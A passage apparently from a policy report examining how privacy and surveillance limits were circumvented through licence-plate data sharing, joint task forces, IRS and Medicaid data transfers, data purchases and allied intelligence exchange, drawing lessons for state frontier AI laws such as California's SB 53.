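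The FISA court was better at checking whether agencies followed its rules than whether a programme was lawful. It learned of the alert list problem only because the government reported it, and for seven years it approved bulk collection after hearing only from the government. The USA Freedom Act later let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side and required the government to publish significant opinions, though the wait for the March 2026 ruling suggests this can be slow.

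Ordinary courts needed someone to leak the facts before they could decide whether the surveillance was legal. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. Four months later, a court order leaked by Snowden showed that Verizon was handing over its customers' records. The ACLU, a Verizon customer, could then prove that the NSA had its data, so the Second Circuit could decide its case.

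Expiry dates also helped bring about reform. Section 215 was due to lapse in June 2015, so Congress could not avoid a vote, and supporters of the programme had to accept reform to keep any of it. The 2026 lapse has put less pressure on Congress because the surveillance orders remain in force after the statute expires.

The companies were the least reliable check, although they were the ones with a duty to their customers. Qwest, a smaller phone company, reportedly refused the NSA's request for calling records because the agency would not get a court order. Yahoo fought in court and lost. The larger phone companies mostly cooperated, and none of the investigations and lawsuits described here led to a penalty for any company.

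## What happened when state privacy laws met federal task forces and shared databases?

The telephone companies' duties came from a federal privacy law, but under a frontier AI law in California or Illinois, the state imposes the duty and the federal government is the outside partner. State privacy laws have worked this way for years, most visibly in immigration enforcement. Several states have restricted what local police may give federal agents, while those police shared databases, task forces and equipment with the agents.

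### Licence-plate readers in California

An automated licence-plate reader photographs passing vehicles and stores each plate number with the place and time. Police can search the images to trace where a car has been. Vendors often host many forces' images on one system, so one force can easily open its records to another.

California's SB 34, passed in 2015, lets a public agency share license plate reader data only with another public agency. It defines a public agency as "the state, any city, county, or city and county", or one of their agencies. Federal agencies do not fit that definition. Some city lawyers have argued that "any city" includes cities in other states.

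According to the California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020), three of the four forces examined were sharing images across most of the country four years after the law took effect. Sacramento County's sheriff had authorised 1,119 recipients, Fresno's police 982 and Marin County's sheriff 554. Staff could not show that they had checked whether a recipient was a public agency or needed the images. All three had approved the Honolulu police, although cars rarely travel between California and Hawaii. None of the four forces had audited its own officers' searches.

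When the audit began, all three forces were sharing images with the Border Patrol's San Diego sector. In 2014 Marin had also authorised sharing with three offices of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Marin's administrator looked for them in December 2018 and found none, because the vendor, Vigilant Solutions, did not display inactive accounts. The three offices reappeared in August 2019, after Vigilant changed the display, and Marin then removed the authorisation. ICE could not see Marin's images while its accounts were inactive, but before the removal it could have regained access by renewing them, without Marin knowing.

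Los Angeles shared its images with only 58 forces, all in its region and under formal agreements, and with no federal agency. Yet it was the only one of the four without a written policy on plate readers. Its administrators had decided to share only with forces that used the same software, to keep control of the images. Four forces are a small sample, but the choice of software seems to have limited sharing more than the written policies did.

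The auditor asked the legislature to require regular audits of searches, a maximum retention period and a model policy from the state's Department of Justice. A 2021 bill, described in the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation Responses*, would have required the model policy but did not become law. In 2025 Governor Newsom cited the budget in vetoing SB 274, which would have had the attorney general audit searches. Los Angeles acted on its own. The California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses* cites a December 2020 police order that covers periodic audits.

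Campaigners did much of the early enforcement. EFF and two ACLU branches obtained records showing that more than 70 California forces were sharing with states that had restricted abortion, and dozens stopped after the groups wrote to them. Marin's sheriff settled an ACLU lawsuit in 2022. inewsource (2022) reported that the settlement affirmed SB 34's ban on sharing with other states, and that La Mesa's police had been waiting for the outcome before deciding whether to resume sharing. In October 2023 Attorney General Rob Bonta sent every force in the state a bulletin with the same interpretation. Dozens still did not comply, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Response to the Office of the Attorney General's Information Bulletin* (2024).

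El Cajon, a city near San Diego, refused. Its police use cameras from Flock Safety, a Georgia company. Bonta's office wrote to the police in August 2024, called the city attorney in June 2025, wrote again that August and sued in October. Bonta accused the city of sharing camera data with the federal government and law enforcement agencies in 26 states, according to KGTV's *California AG Bonta sues El Cajon*. In January 2026, more than 100 agencies outside California still had access to El Cajon's system, which had detected over 682,000 vehicles in the previous 30 days, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*. Other California police forces that use Flock had changed their privacy settings to limit sharing to agencies within the state.

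El Cajon accepts that SB 34 bars sharing with federal agencies and disputes only whether the ban covers police in other states. But a sheriff in Texas or Florida who receives the data can pass it to federal agents, and California cannot prevent that. CalMatters (2025) noted that the data could also reach states with different policies on immigrants and abortion. inewsource (2025) reported that Escondido's city attorney had once made the same argument as El Cajon, though Escondido later changed its practice. The El Cajon case was still in court in October 2026, according to Coffey (2026), in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*, so lawyers were still arguing over the meaning of "public agency" 11 years after the law passed.

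The state's driving licence records raised a similar fear. In June 2026 legislators were in a standoff with the Department of Motor Vehicles over sharing the records with other states, and immigrant advocates worried that the records would then reach ICE (Johnson and Fry, 2026, *California Legislature in standoff with DMV over sharing driver license data*).

SB 34 also lets individuals sue, but appeal courts now disagree about who qualifies. According to the law firm Manatt's briefing *Reading the Fine Print*, a February 2026 decision led to many proposed class actions against businesses that run plate readers. In July another panel held that a "subjective belief" in an invasion of privacy is not enough, according to the California Courts' *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026). The ACLU and EFF have urged the state's Supreme Court to review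 that ruling, arguing that the mass collection of plate data is itself the harm (King, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, 2026).

### Flock's network in Illinois and Washington

Since January 2024, Illinois law has barred police from sharing license plate data to help enforce another state's abortion restrictions or to investigate people because of their immigration status. An out-of-state police force must promise in writing not to use the data for either purpose. Because the law limits sharing by purpose, it allows more cooperation against ordinary crime than California's rule, but it works only if someone knows why an officer ran a search.

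In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The news site 404 Media found the search in police logs. The cameras included some in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. Illinois's Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, asked the state's attorney general to investigate the suburb's police. His office said their data had been searched 262 times for immigration-related reasons between mid-January and April.

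Giannoulias's office then audited a sample of local police forces. In August 2025 he announced that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, search Illinois data, and said this broke state law. He did not say that the agents had been looking for immigrants. Flock had been running pilot programmes with federal agencies. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company had communicated poorly and had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused the pilots, which ended that access in Illinois after agents had already used it.

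Washington State's Keep Washington Working Act of 2019 stops local police from giving federal immigration authorities non-public personal information in non-criminal matters, unless another law requires it. Researchers at the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights used public records requests to get Flock's search logs from police forces. In October 2025 they published their results in *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, which describes three ways federal agents could benefit from local cameras:

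- At least eight forces had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol at some point that year.
- The Border Patrol appeared to have had access to the networks of at least ten forces that had not explicitly authorised it.
- Police elsewhere had run searches on behalf of ICE.

Flock's logs record who searched and the reason they typed, but not what they did with the results, so the study cannot show how many arrests followed. Some cities, including Redmond and Lynnwood, turned off their cameras after the findings came out.

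The transfers in all three states took place without any statutory exemption for federal work. They resulted from default settings, old authorisations and a vendor's side agreement. Officials who wanted to obey the law sometimes did not know that the data was leaving. In each state, the people who discovered the transfers could read sharing lists or search logs. Journalists and academics got many of the logs through public records laws, which do not cover the filings that frontier developers make to the states.

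### Joint task forces

California's Values Act, passed in 2017 as SB 54, bars state and local police from using money or staff for immigration enforcement. They may not ask about a person's immigration status or hold someone in jail at ICE's request. But local detectives work with federal agents on drugs, gangs and human trafficking, often on the same team, and legislators did not want to end that work.

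The Act therefore lets police take part in a joint task force and share confidential information with its other members if three conditions are met. The task force's primary purpose must not be immigration enforcement, the officers' duties must relate primarily to violations of other laws, and taking part must not violate local policy. New Jersey's attorney general included a similar exception in a 2018 directive to the state's police.

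The weakness is that "primary purpose" describes the task force as a whole, not each exchange of information within it. A federal agent on a drug task force may also have the power to make immigration arrests. Once a local officer sends that agent a driver's name, the officer has little control over how the agent uses it.

In June 2025 a sheriff's deputy in Mesa County, Colorado, stopped a 19-year-old university student who was born in Brazil. He posted her details to a group on the encrypted messaging app Signal that local and federal officers used to catch drug smugglers. Federal agents arrested her soon afterwards, and she spent about two weeks in immigration detention. The sheriff's office said it had not known that anyone was using the group for immigration enforcement, and withdrew its staff from the group.

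A month earlier, Colorado had strengthened its ban on giving personal information to immigration authorities and applied it to individual public employees, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Attorney General Phil Weiser sued the deputy in July 2025, and the sheriff suspended him without pay. This was a single incident, and it came to light partly because the student's detention attracted publicity. An officer who sent the same message about someone with no friends or lawyer nearby might never have been questioned.

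As a check on this, California's Act requires police who commit staff or resources to a task force to report each year to the state Department of Justice. They must report the task force's purpose, its member agencies, how many people it arrested and how many of those arrests were for immigration enforcement. The attorney general must publish totals. The figures would not reveal an individual improper message, but they would show if a drug task force had begun making many immigration arrests.

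### The Values Act in court

The Trump administration sued California in 2018, arguing that the Values Act and two related laws obstructed federal immigration enforcement. In *United States v. California* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let the Values Act stand. The judges accepted that the Act might well frustrate federal enforcement, but held that California could refuse to help because the Constitution does not allow Congress to order a state's officers to carry out a federal programme. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. That year, a state appeal court held that Huntington Beach had to follow the Act, despite the city's claim that it had a right to run its police without state interference.

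California had less success in court with laws that applied to more than its own officials. One of the related laws required the state attorney general to inspect detention centres that held immigrants. The Ninth Circuit accepted most of it but objected to a requirement to review the circumstances of detainees' arrest and transfer, because that requirement burdened only centres that held people for the federal government.

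The other law fined private employers who voluntarily let immigration agents into non-public parts of a workplace without a warrant. The trial judge blocked that rule in 2018 because it penalised companies for choosing to deal with the federal government, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling did not change his decision.

The rulings give a state firm control over its own police but much weaker control over a private company's cooperation with federal agents. Frontier developers are private companies, so a state that regulates them can't use the strongest argument for the Values Act. SB 53's neutral rules avoid the employer rule's defect, but a law that barred developers from voluntarily giving a federal agency a model without safeguards would look a lot like the rule the judge blocked.

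### The FBI's secrecy agreements

A cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay after one model, imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and location. The Federal Communications Commission required local police to coordinate with the FBI before they acquired one, and the FBI required them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The FBI said it did this because criminals and terrorists would learn to evade the device if they knew how it worked.

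Baltimore's police and prosecutors signed an agreement with the FBI in 2011 to keep the cell-site simulator, a device that locates phones, out of court documents and testimony. They also agreed to drop a case at the FBI's request if continuing would reveal the device. In 2014 a Baltimore detective cited the agreement when he refused to answer a judge's questions about how police had found a suspect's phone. The judge threatened to hold him in contempt, and prosecutors withdrew the evidence. In April 2015 another detective testified that the department had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007.

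Maryland's Court of Special Appeals rejected this secrecy in *State v. Andrews* (2016). Police looking for a man wanted for attempted murder had obtained a court order for a "pen register", a tool that records the numbers a phone connects to, without telling the judge that they meant to use a cell-site simulator. They tracked the man's phone to a house, arrested him and found a gun. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeals court agreed. It held that police needed a warrant based on probable cause, and that an agreement to hide such information from judges kept the judges from doing their constitutional job.

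New York's public records law also prevailed over one of the agreements. The Erie County sheriff refused to release records about his simulator, so the New York Civil Liberties Union sued, and in 2015 a state judge ordered him to disclose them. The records showed that his office had used the device 47 times in about four years and had apparently obtained a court order only once. That year the FBI said its agreements did not stop officers from telling a court they had used a simulator, and the Justice Department began requiring its own agents to get a warrant in most cases.

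These agreements worked mainly because nobody challenged them. They could not cancel a state's duties to its courts or under its records law, and when a defendant or campaigner did challenge them, judges enforced the state rule. SB 53's strict-conflict clause could change that result for a federal AI contract, because the state has agreed that its Act should yield. Challengers would also be harder to find, because someone at risk from a poorly tested model usually has no court case in which to ask about it, whereas a person on trial has a lawyer and a right to test the evidence.

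### Contractors under Illinois's biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. But the Act does not apply to "a contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of a state agency or local government when working for that body.

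In *Enriquez v. Navy Pier* (2022), a worker sued the non-profit company that runs Navy Pier, an entertainment complex on Chicago's lakefront, over its collection of workers' biometric data. An Illinois appeal court upheld the dismissal of the case because the company was a contractor for the public authority that owns the pier. The exemption meant that no part of the Act applied to the company, even though its handling of its own staff's data had little to do with any government secret or public emergency. The decision was an unpublished order, so other courts are not bound to follow it.

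The exemption did not protect every company with government customers. Clearview AI built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet and sold access to police forces. The ACLU sued it under the Act in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies nationwide access to the database, and to stop selling it to Illinois state and local agencies for five years. It could still sell to federal agencies.

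The biometric exemption covers state and local work and SB 53's clause covers federal contracts, so they will rarely apply to the same project. Their wording still shows how much depends on the drafting. The task-force exemption is a third model:

| | Values Act, joint task forces | Biometric Act, government contractors | SB 53, strict-conflict clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose partnership counts | Police on a joint task force | Contractor, subcontractor or agent of an Illinois public body | Frontier developer with a federal contract |
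| What triggers it | The task force and the officers' duties mainly concern other crimes | The company is working for the public body | The Act strictly conflicts with the contract |
| What gives way | Limits on joint work and sharing within the task force | The whole Act, for that work | Only the conflicting duty |
| Regular report to the state | Yes, yearly | No | No |

If California had copied the biometric exemption for federal contractors, a developer building a model for the Pentagon would have no obligations to the state for that work. It could skip its published safety tests even if the Pentagon had no objection to them. SB 53's strict-conflict clause is considerably narrower, because the developer must still test the model unless the contract makes that impossible.

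The biometric law provides a better check than SB 53 on companies that claim an exemption too broadly. The worker at Navy Pier lost his case, but he made the company defend its contractor status before a judge. Under SB 53, the attorney general is mainly responsible for challenging such claims, and may never learn that a developer has relied on the contract clause.

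## What happened when federal agencies obtained data through sharing exceptions or purchase?

Federal agencies hold tax returns, health insurance records and benefit applications that other federal agencies want. People provided this information for one purpose, often because they had to. In the 1970s, after Watergate, Congress restricted its reuse but wrote exceptions into the same laws. An agency can also avoid most of those restrictions by buying data from a company.

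### Routine use under the Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. One exception covers a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency decides which uses are compatible. It publishes a notice describing the use, allows 30 days for comments, and can then disclose records without anyone else's approval.

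Courts have occasionally enforced the compatibility test. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), navy investigators had given a file on a criminal investigation of a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the two agencies' purposes had to converge to some real degree, and that an employer's general interest in its staff's integrity was not enough.

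A person who proves that an agency shared their records unlawfully may still receive no compensation. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot had told the Social Security Administration, but not the aviation regulator, that he had HIV. The Social Security Administration gave his records to transport investigators, and the trial judge found that the government had broken the Privacy Act. The Supreme Court held that the pilot could recover only financial losses, and he claimed none.

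Agencies still use these notices to open whole databases. In July 2026 the administration issued one for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash welfare programme. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Trump* (2026) describes it as an attempt to disclose recipients' data to the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. California and other states sued in August. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a New York judge refused to block what appears to be the same plan because the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm.

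### Tax records

Section 6103 of the tax code makes almost everything the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds about a taxpayer confidential. Investigators of non-tax crimes generally need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer filed. Under paragraph (i)(2), they need only a written request to get information the IRS received from other sources. The same rule covers a taxpayer's name, address and identification number, even though these usually come from the taxpayer.

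The request must include the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive it. These conditions suit an investigator who already has a suspect and wants financial records, but ICE wanted the addresses.

The IRS and ICE signed an agreement in 2025 to share information for criminal immigration cases. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE requested the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS disclosed 47,289, or 3.7 per cent. It matched 90.3 per cent of those by name and taxpayer number, without comparing the address ICE supplied with its own records. Raymond's *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) reports that ICE only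 had to put a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, which did not have to be a real ZIP code. The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the results.

On 11 February 2026 the government admitted to the courts that some of ICE's address entries had been defective because they read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name or number. The IRS estimated that this affected fewer than 5 per cent of the disclosures, or at most about 2,360 people. The estimate covers only visibly incomplete addresses, so it does not measure how many disclosures broke the law.

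Three lawsuits have produced results that look contradictory:

- ***Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*** challenged the agreement itself. In an opinion of February 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the challengers were unlikely to win, because the IRS must disclose this kind of information when it receives a valid request.
- ***Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*** challenged the procedure the IRS had actually used. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked it in November 2025, finding in *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025) that the disclosures broke section 6103 and that the IRS had not explained its departure from strict confidentiality. The D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction on 8 September 2026.
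- ***Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent*** led a Massachusetts judge to bar ICE and DHS in February 2026 from using the data they had received. The government's appeal was before the First Circuit in the autumn.

The two D.C. Circuit rulings are consistent. In *Centro* the challengers argued that Congress never meant paragraph (i)(2) to allow bulk collection of addresses. The judges found no such limit in the text, so a request's size does not make it unlawful. In the later case the IRS lost because it had skipped two conditions that are in the text: it had not required an address for each taxpayer, and it had not limited disclosure to people working on the investigations. The government had argued that an official could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that began with a high-level look at agency data.

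The IRS can still share addresses if it strictly complies with section 6103. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which filed briefs against the government, describes the injunction more broadly as a prohibition on sharing. ICE was not a defendant in the Washington case, so only the Massachusetts order covers the copies ICE already holds. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that First Circuit judges suggested at the 7 October hearing that the government's reading could let it access nearly anyone's tax returns. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

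Section 6103 has stronger penalties than the Privacy Act. An official who wilfully discloses tax information commits a felony, and a taxpayer can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure unless the government relied on a good-faith misreading of the law. FedScoop quoted the appeals court's warning that the IRS was "on notice twice over" about its disclosures in the summer of 2025, which would make it harder to claim good faith next time.

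### Medicaid records

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, run by the states with federal money. States send enrolment data to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). For years CMS had promised to use the data only to run health programmes, and since at least 2013 ICE had followed a policy of not using it for immigration enforcement.

In June 2025 CMS started giving ICE Medicaid data. AP revealed the transfer that month, and it covered people in California, Illinois, Washington State and Washington, D.C. (AP, *20 states sue after the Trump administration releases private Medicaid data*). The states that sued alleged that CMS had shared the data secretly and over internal objections (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*). A formal agreement in July covered nearly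 80 million patients, and the documents became public only after 404 Media and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued (Fortune, 2026).

On 12 August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria stopped CMS from sharing the suing states' data with ICE. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) found that CMS appeared to have given ICE access to everything about every patient, including citizens. Chhabria held that the agencies had probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires reasons for a change of policy, because they had not weighed the effect on Medicaid. He did not hold that the sharing itself was illegal.

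After the agencies wrote down their reasons, Chhabria let part of the plan proceed. His second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (December 2025) allowed CMS to share five kinds of basic information, such as addresses and dates of birth, about people not lawfully living in the country. He relied partly on a provision Congress passed in 1952, 13 years before it created Medicaid, that requires any federal agency to tell immigration authorities, on request, what its records show about the identity and location of foreigners. The Privacy Act did not help the states, since it has an exception for law enforcement and protects only citizens and permanent residents.

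CMS went beyond the order within days, sending ICE a dataset on 7 January 2026 that covered millions of people, some of them in the country legally. A separate dataset on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. For more than two months the states asked whether ICE had received data on people with legal status. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (State of California, 2026) reproduces the government's replies, one of which said ICE was still trying to "wrap its arms around" the unclear cases. Government lawyers also said ICE had not loaded the data into its enforcement systems, and later said ICE would delete it.

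At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for the time being, according to Adlin (2026), *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. Chhabria ordered a pause in late May. In July the government admitted that CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the January dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the file, searched more widely, and found that half a dozen users still had copies from January.

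ICE had also passed the January data to Palantir, a data analysis company, according to LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Palantir runs an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. The company says it purged the dataset because the government told it to. An ICE official told the court that technical difficulties made it hard to promise that searches had found every version of the data.

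On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE cannot have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was sceptical about access to data on two groups with temporary permission to stay, and told the states and the government to agree on the details. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported that order. No agreement appears to be public.

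### Buying the data

Many phone apps collect their users' locations and sell the data to advertisers and data brokers, who resell it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts what phone companies give the government, generally does not cover brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have taken the view that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy.

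A panel of advisers examined this market for Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, and finished its report in January 2022. Her office released a declassified version in June 2023 after Senator Ron Wyden pressed for it. The panel found that purchased data was valuable for intelligence work, covered nearly everyone, and was often as sensitive as information that agencies could once obtain only by targeting a particular person.

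Intelligence agencies' rules treated purchased data as "publicly available", a category with few restrictions. The category made sense for newspapers and telephone directories, but the panel thought it unsuitable for data on the movements of millions of phones. The panel also recommended that agencies catalogue the data they bought, because they did not fully know what they had.

In September 2023 the Homeland Security Inspector General reported that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had bought phone location data and used it without first completing the privacy assessments that federal law requires. The department's privacy office had not enforced its rules. One Customs and Border Protection employee had used the data to track co-workers. The Inspector General recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment, but ICE refused, saying the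 data was important to its investigations. ICE said in early 2024 that it had stopped, but in autumn 2025 404 Media reported that it was again buying access to a phone-tracking tool.

Congress does not appear to have passed a general limit on these purchases. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could keep buying what American agencies could not. That argument justifies restricting the brokers as well as the agencies, but the restriction Congress placed on brokers that month only stopped them from selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries. In May 2024 the Director of National Intelligence's office issued a framework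 for sensitive purchased data, which a later director can withdraw. Montana banned its own agencies from making such purchases in 2025.

### Why the checks came late

| Data | Collected for | Legal basis for the new use | First known use | First outside ruling or report against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax addresses | Collecting tax | Exception for non-tax criminal cases | Summer 2025 | Court order, November 2025 |
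| Medicaid records | Health insurance | 1952 immigration statute and law-enforcement exceptions | June 2025 | Court order, August 2025 |
| Phone locations | Apps and advertising | Purchase, outside most privacy statutes | By 2019 | Inspector General, September 2023 |

In each row, the new use began before any judge or inspector had examined how it worked in practice. A Washington judge had declined to block the tax agreement before the IRS began processing ICE's requests, but that case concerned the agreement's terms, not the procedure the IRS later used. The data still served its original purpose, so the people who had supplied it saw no change. Officials also did not have to ask Congress for anything, because they could use an existing exception written for something smaller or older.

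Judges acted within months in the tax and Medicaid cases, much sooner than in the telephone cases, because the facts came out quickly and the challengers could show harm. The states in the Medicaid case had supplied the data themselves and could point to patients who might avoid care. But Judge Chhabria's orders could not reliably retrieve files that staff had copied and shared in a chat.

Specific conditions were easier to enforce in court than general purposes. The D.C. Circuit could enforce the phrase "personally and directly engaged", whereas "law enforcement" in the Privacy Act's exception placed little limit on ICE. SB 53's contract clause contains one demanding word, "strictly", but doesn't require a written request or a named recipient that a court could later check.

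An agency could reuse an AI capability in much the same way. A developer might give a government laboratory a model without its usual safeguards so that the laboratory can measure how well the model plans cyberattacks. Another agency might then want that version for real operations. The state laws do not treat handing over a model mainly for evaluation as deployment, and they do not appear to require the developer to report it if the recipient later uses the model for something else.

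## What happened when data passed between allied countries?

In the tax and Medicaid cases, agencies took data from other parts of their own government. Intelligence agencies also exchange data with allies, and critics have long suspected them of doing so to get around their own countries' laws. Two allies that are each barred from spying freely on their own citizens could spy on each other's citizens and swap the results.

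This suspicion is partly that information gets less legal protection when it comes through an ally, and partly that officials turn to allies on purpose to get what their own law denies them. Courts and inspectors have confirmed the first claim several times, but there is much less evidence for the second.

The main alliance in these cases is the Five Eyes, in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted communications. The partners promise to respect the privacy of each other's citizens. But the Office of the CSE Commissioner, which reviewed Canada's signals agency at the time, reported in *Highlights of Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2015–2016* that a partner may break that promise in exceptional circumstances if it thinks its national interest requires it.

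### Canada's requests to its allies

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) needs a Federal Court warrant for intrusive methods such as wiretapping. Canada's signals agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), may not target Canadians anywhere in its own operations. It may help CSIS target them, but only within the limits that apply to CSIS.

In 2007 CSIS asked Justice Edmond Blanchard for a warrant to intercept the communications of ten people in Canada and abroad. A CSE official, James Abbott, told the judge that CSE would ask allied agencies to help. Blanchard refused to authorise interception abroad because CSIS conceded that it would probably break local laws.

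In October 2008 the deputy attorney general advised CSIS by letter that it did not need a warrant to ask a foreign agency to intercept someone's communications, according to Justice Richard Mosley's *Redacted Amended Further Reasons for Order* (2013). Mosley found no analysis in the letter to support this. In January 2009 CSIS applied to him for a new kind of warrant, arguing that CSE would do all the intercepting from inside Canada. Abbott gave evidence again, but this time he did not mention the allies.

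Mosley granted the warrant and issued his full reasons on 4 May 2009. CSIS made its first request for allied help under this arrangement on 7 May. By September, CSIS was telling its regional offices in a memorandum that using allied systems would be "the norm".

The court found out four years later from a public report by Robert Décary, the commissioner who reviewed CSE's work. He had recommended that CSIS give the court more evidence about the help it was getting. Mosley read the recommendation in August 2013 and summoned the agencies' lawyers. Abbott then testified that he and government lawyers had "crafted" his 2009 evidence to leave out the allies.

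Mosley concluded that CSIS had strategically omitted the information, in consultation with its lawyers, and so had breached its duty of candour. That duty is strict in warrant hearings because the judge hears only the government's side. He also ruled that CSIS's general power to investigate threats did not allow it to make the requests. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Redacted Reasons for Judgment by the Court* (2014) upheld both conclusions. The court added that CSIS needs a warrant for intrusive surveillance whether it does the work itself or has a foreign service do it.

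This case comes closer than any other here to proving deliberate evasion. When Décary questioned the practice, CSE argued that it could ask a foreign agency to do in its own territory what CSIS and CSE could not do in Canada without a warrant. Critics accuse allies of almost exactly this. Gordon Cameron, the security-cleared lawyer whom Mosley appointed to assist the court, called the government's theory "effectively an end run" around the warrant rules.

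Two facts weaken the accusation. CSIS asked for allied help only with people who were already under a warrant, and only while the warrant lasted, so a judge had accepted the grounds for watching each of them. The officials also had legal advice that the requests were lawful, and Décary himself accepted the government's argument. But CSIS did avoid a judge's control over the allies' part in the work. Its memorandum recognised that the allies might guess whom it was investigating, and it could not control what they did with that knowledge. An ally might stop a Canadian at its border.

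Parliament then widened the court's powers. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-44* (Porteous, Valiquet and Béchard, 2014) explains that the government's bill allowed the Federal Court to issue warrants for surveillance abroad regardless of foreign law. The bill passed, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's guide, *Understanding Bill C-44*, lists that power among its main changes. CSIS therefore got most of what it had wanted in 2007, but it has to apply to a judge for a warrant.

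A separate problem arose with metadata, the information about who contacted whom, when and how. Canadian law requires CSE to protect Canadians' privacy, which includes disguising identifying details before it shares metadata with allies. CSE discovered that it had not properly disguised these details in some types of metadata it shared with all four partners. It told the commissioner and the defence minister, and suspended the sharing. Décary's successor, Jean-Pierre Plouffe, found that CSE had broken the law unintentionally, through a lack of due diligence (Office of the CSE Commissioner, *Commissioner Plouffe's report is tabled in Parliament*, 2016).

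After the suspension, CSE again wrongly gave allies information that identified Canadians, according to CBC News' *Spy agency says it 'improperly' shared Canadians' data with international partners* (June 2025).

### Britain's secret rules

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, Liberty, Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears cases against the intelligence services. They objected to Britain receiving material that the NSA had collected through Prism, which takes data from internet companies, and Upstream, which taps cables.

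The case forced the government to disclose some of its internal rules. The signals agency GCHQ could ask the Americans for raw intercepts if it already had a British warrant for them. It could also ask without a warrant if the request was not a "deliberate circumvention" of British surveillance law, for instance because GCHQ lacked the technical means to collect the messages itself. The government said it had never made a request without a warrant.

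The Investigatory Powers Tribunal decided in December 2014 that the arrangements were lawful now that people could know about them. Its *Order* (2015), issued on 6 February, declared that the same arrangements had breached the European Convention on Human Rights before the disclosures. The convention allows interference with private communications only under rules that people can discover. Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others* notes that this was the first complaint the tribunal had upheld against the intelligence services in its 15 years. Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal* describes the ruling as finding that GCHQ had unlawfully accessed millions of people's communications.

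That description is fair, but the government made the sharing lawful just by publishing a summary of rules it already had, so GCHQ did not have to collect less.

The tribunal then examined whether the services had handled the claimants' own messages unlawfully (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2015). It ruled for two of the groups because GCHQ had kept one group's emails too long and had not followed its own procedure when selecting the other's for examination. GCHQ had intercepted both groups' messages itself, so neither ruling concerned American material. The tribunal does not tell unsuccessful claimants whether the services intercepted their messages, so the other groups did not find out.

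Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had already investigated the accusation of deliberate evasion. In July 2013 it called the accusation unfounded, because a minister had signed a warrant in every case it examined where GCHQ asked the United States for the content of messages. As in Canada, the targets were people the agency already had permission to watch. However, the committee relied on what GCHQ showed it and looked only at Prism.

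### The view from Strasbourg

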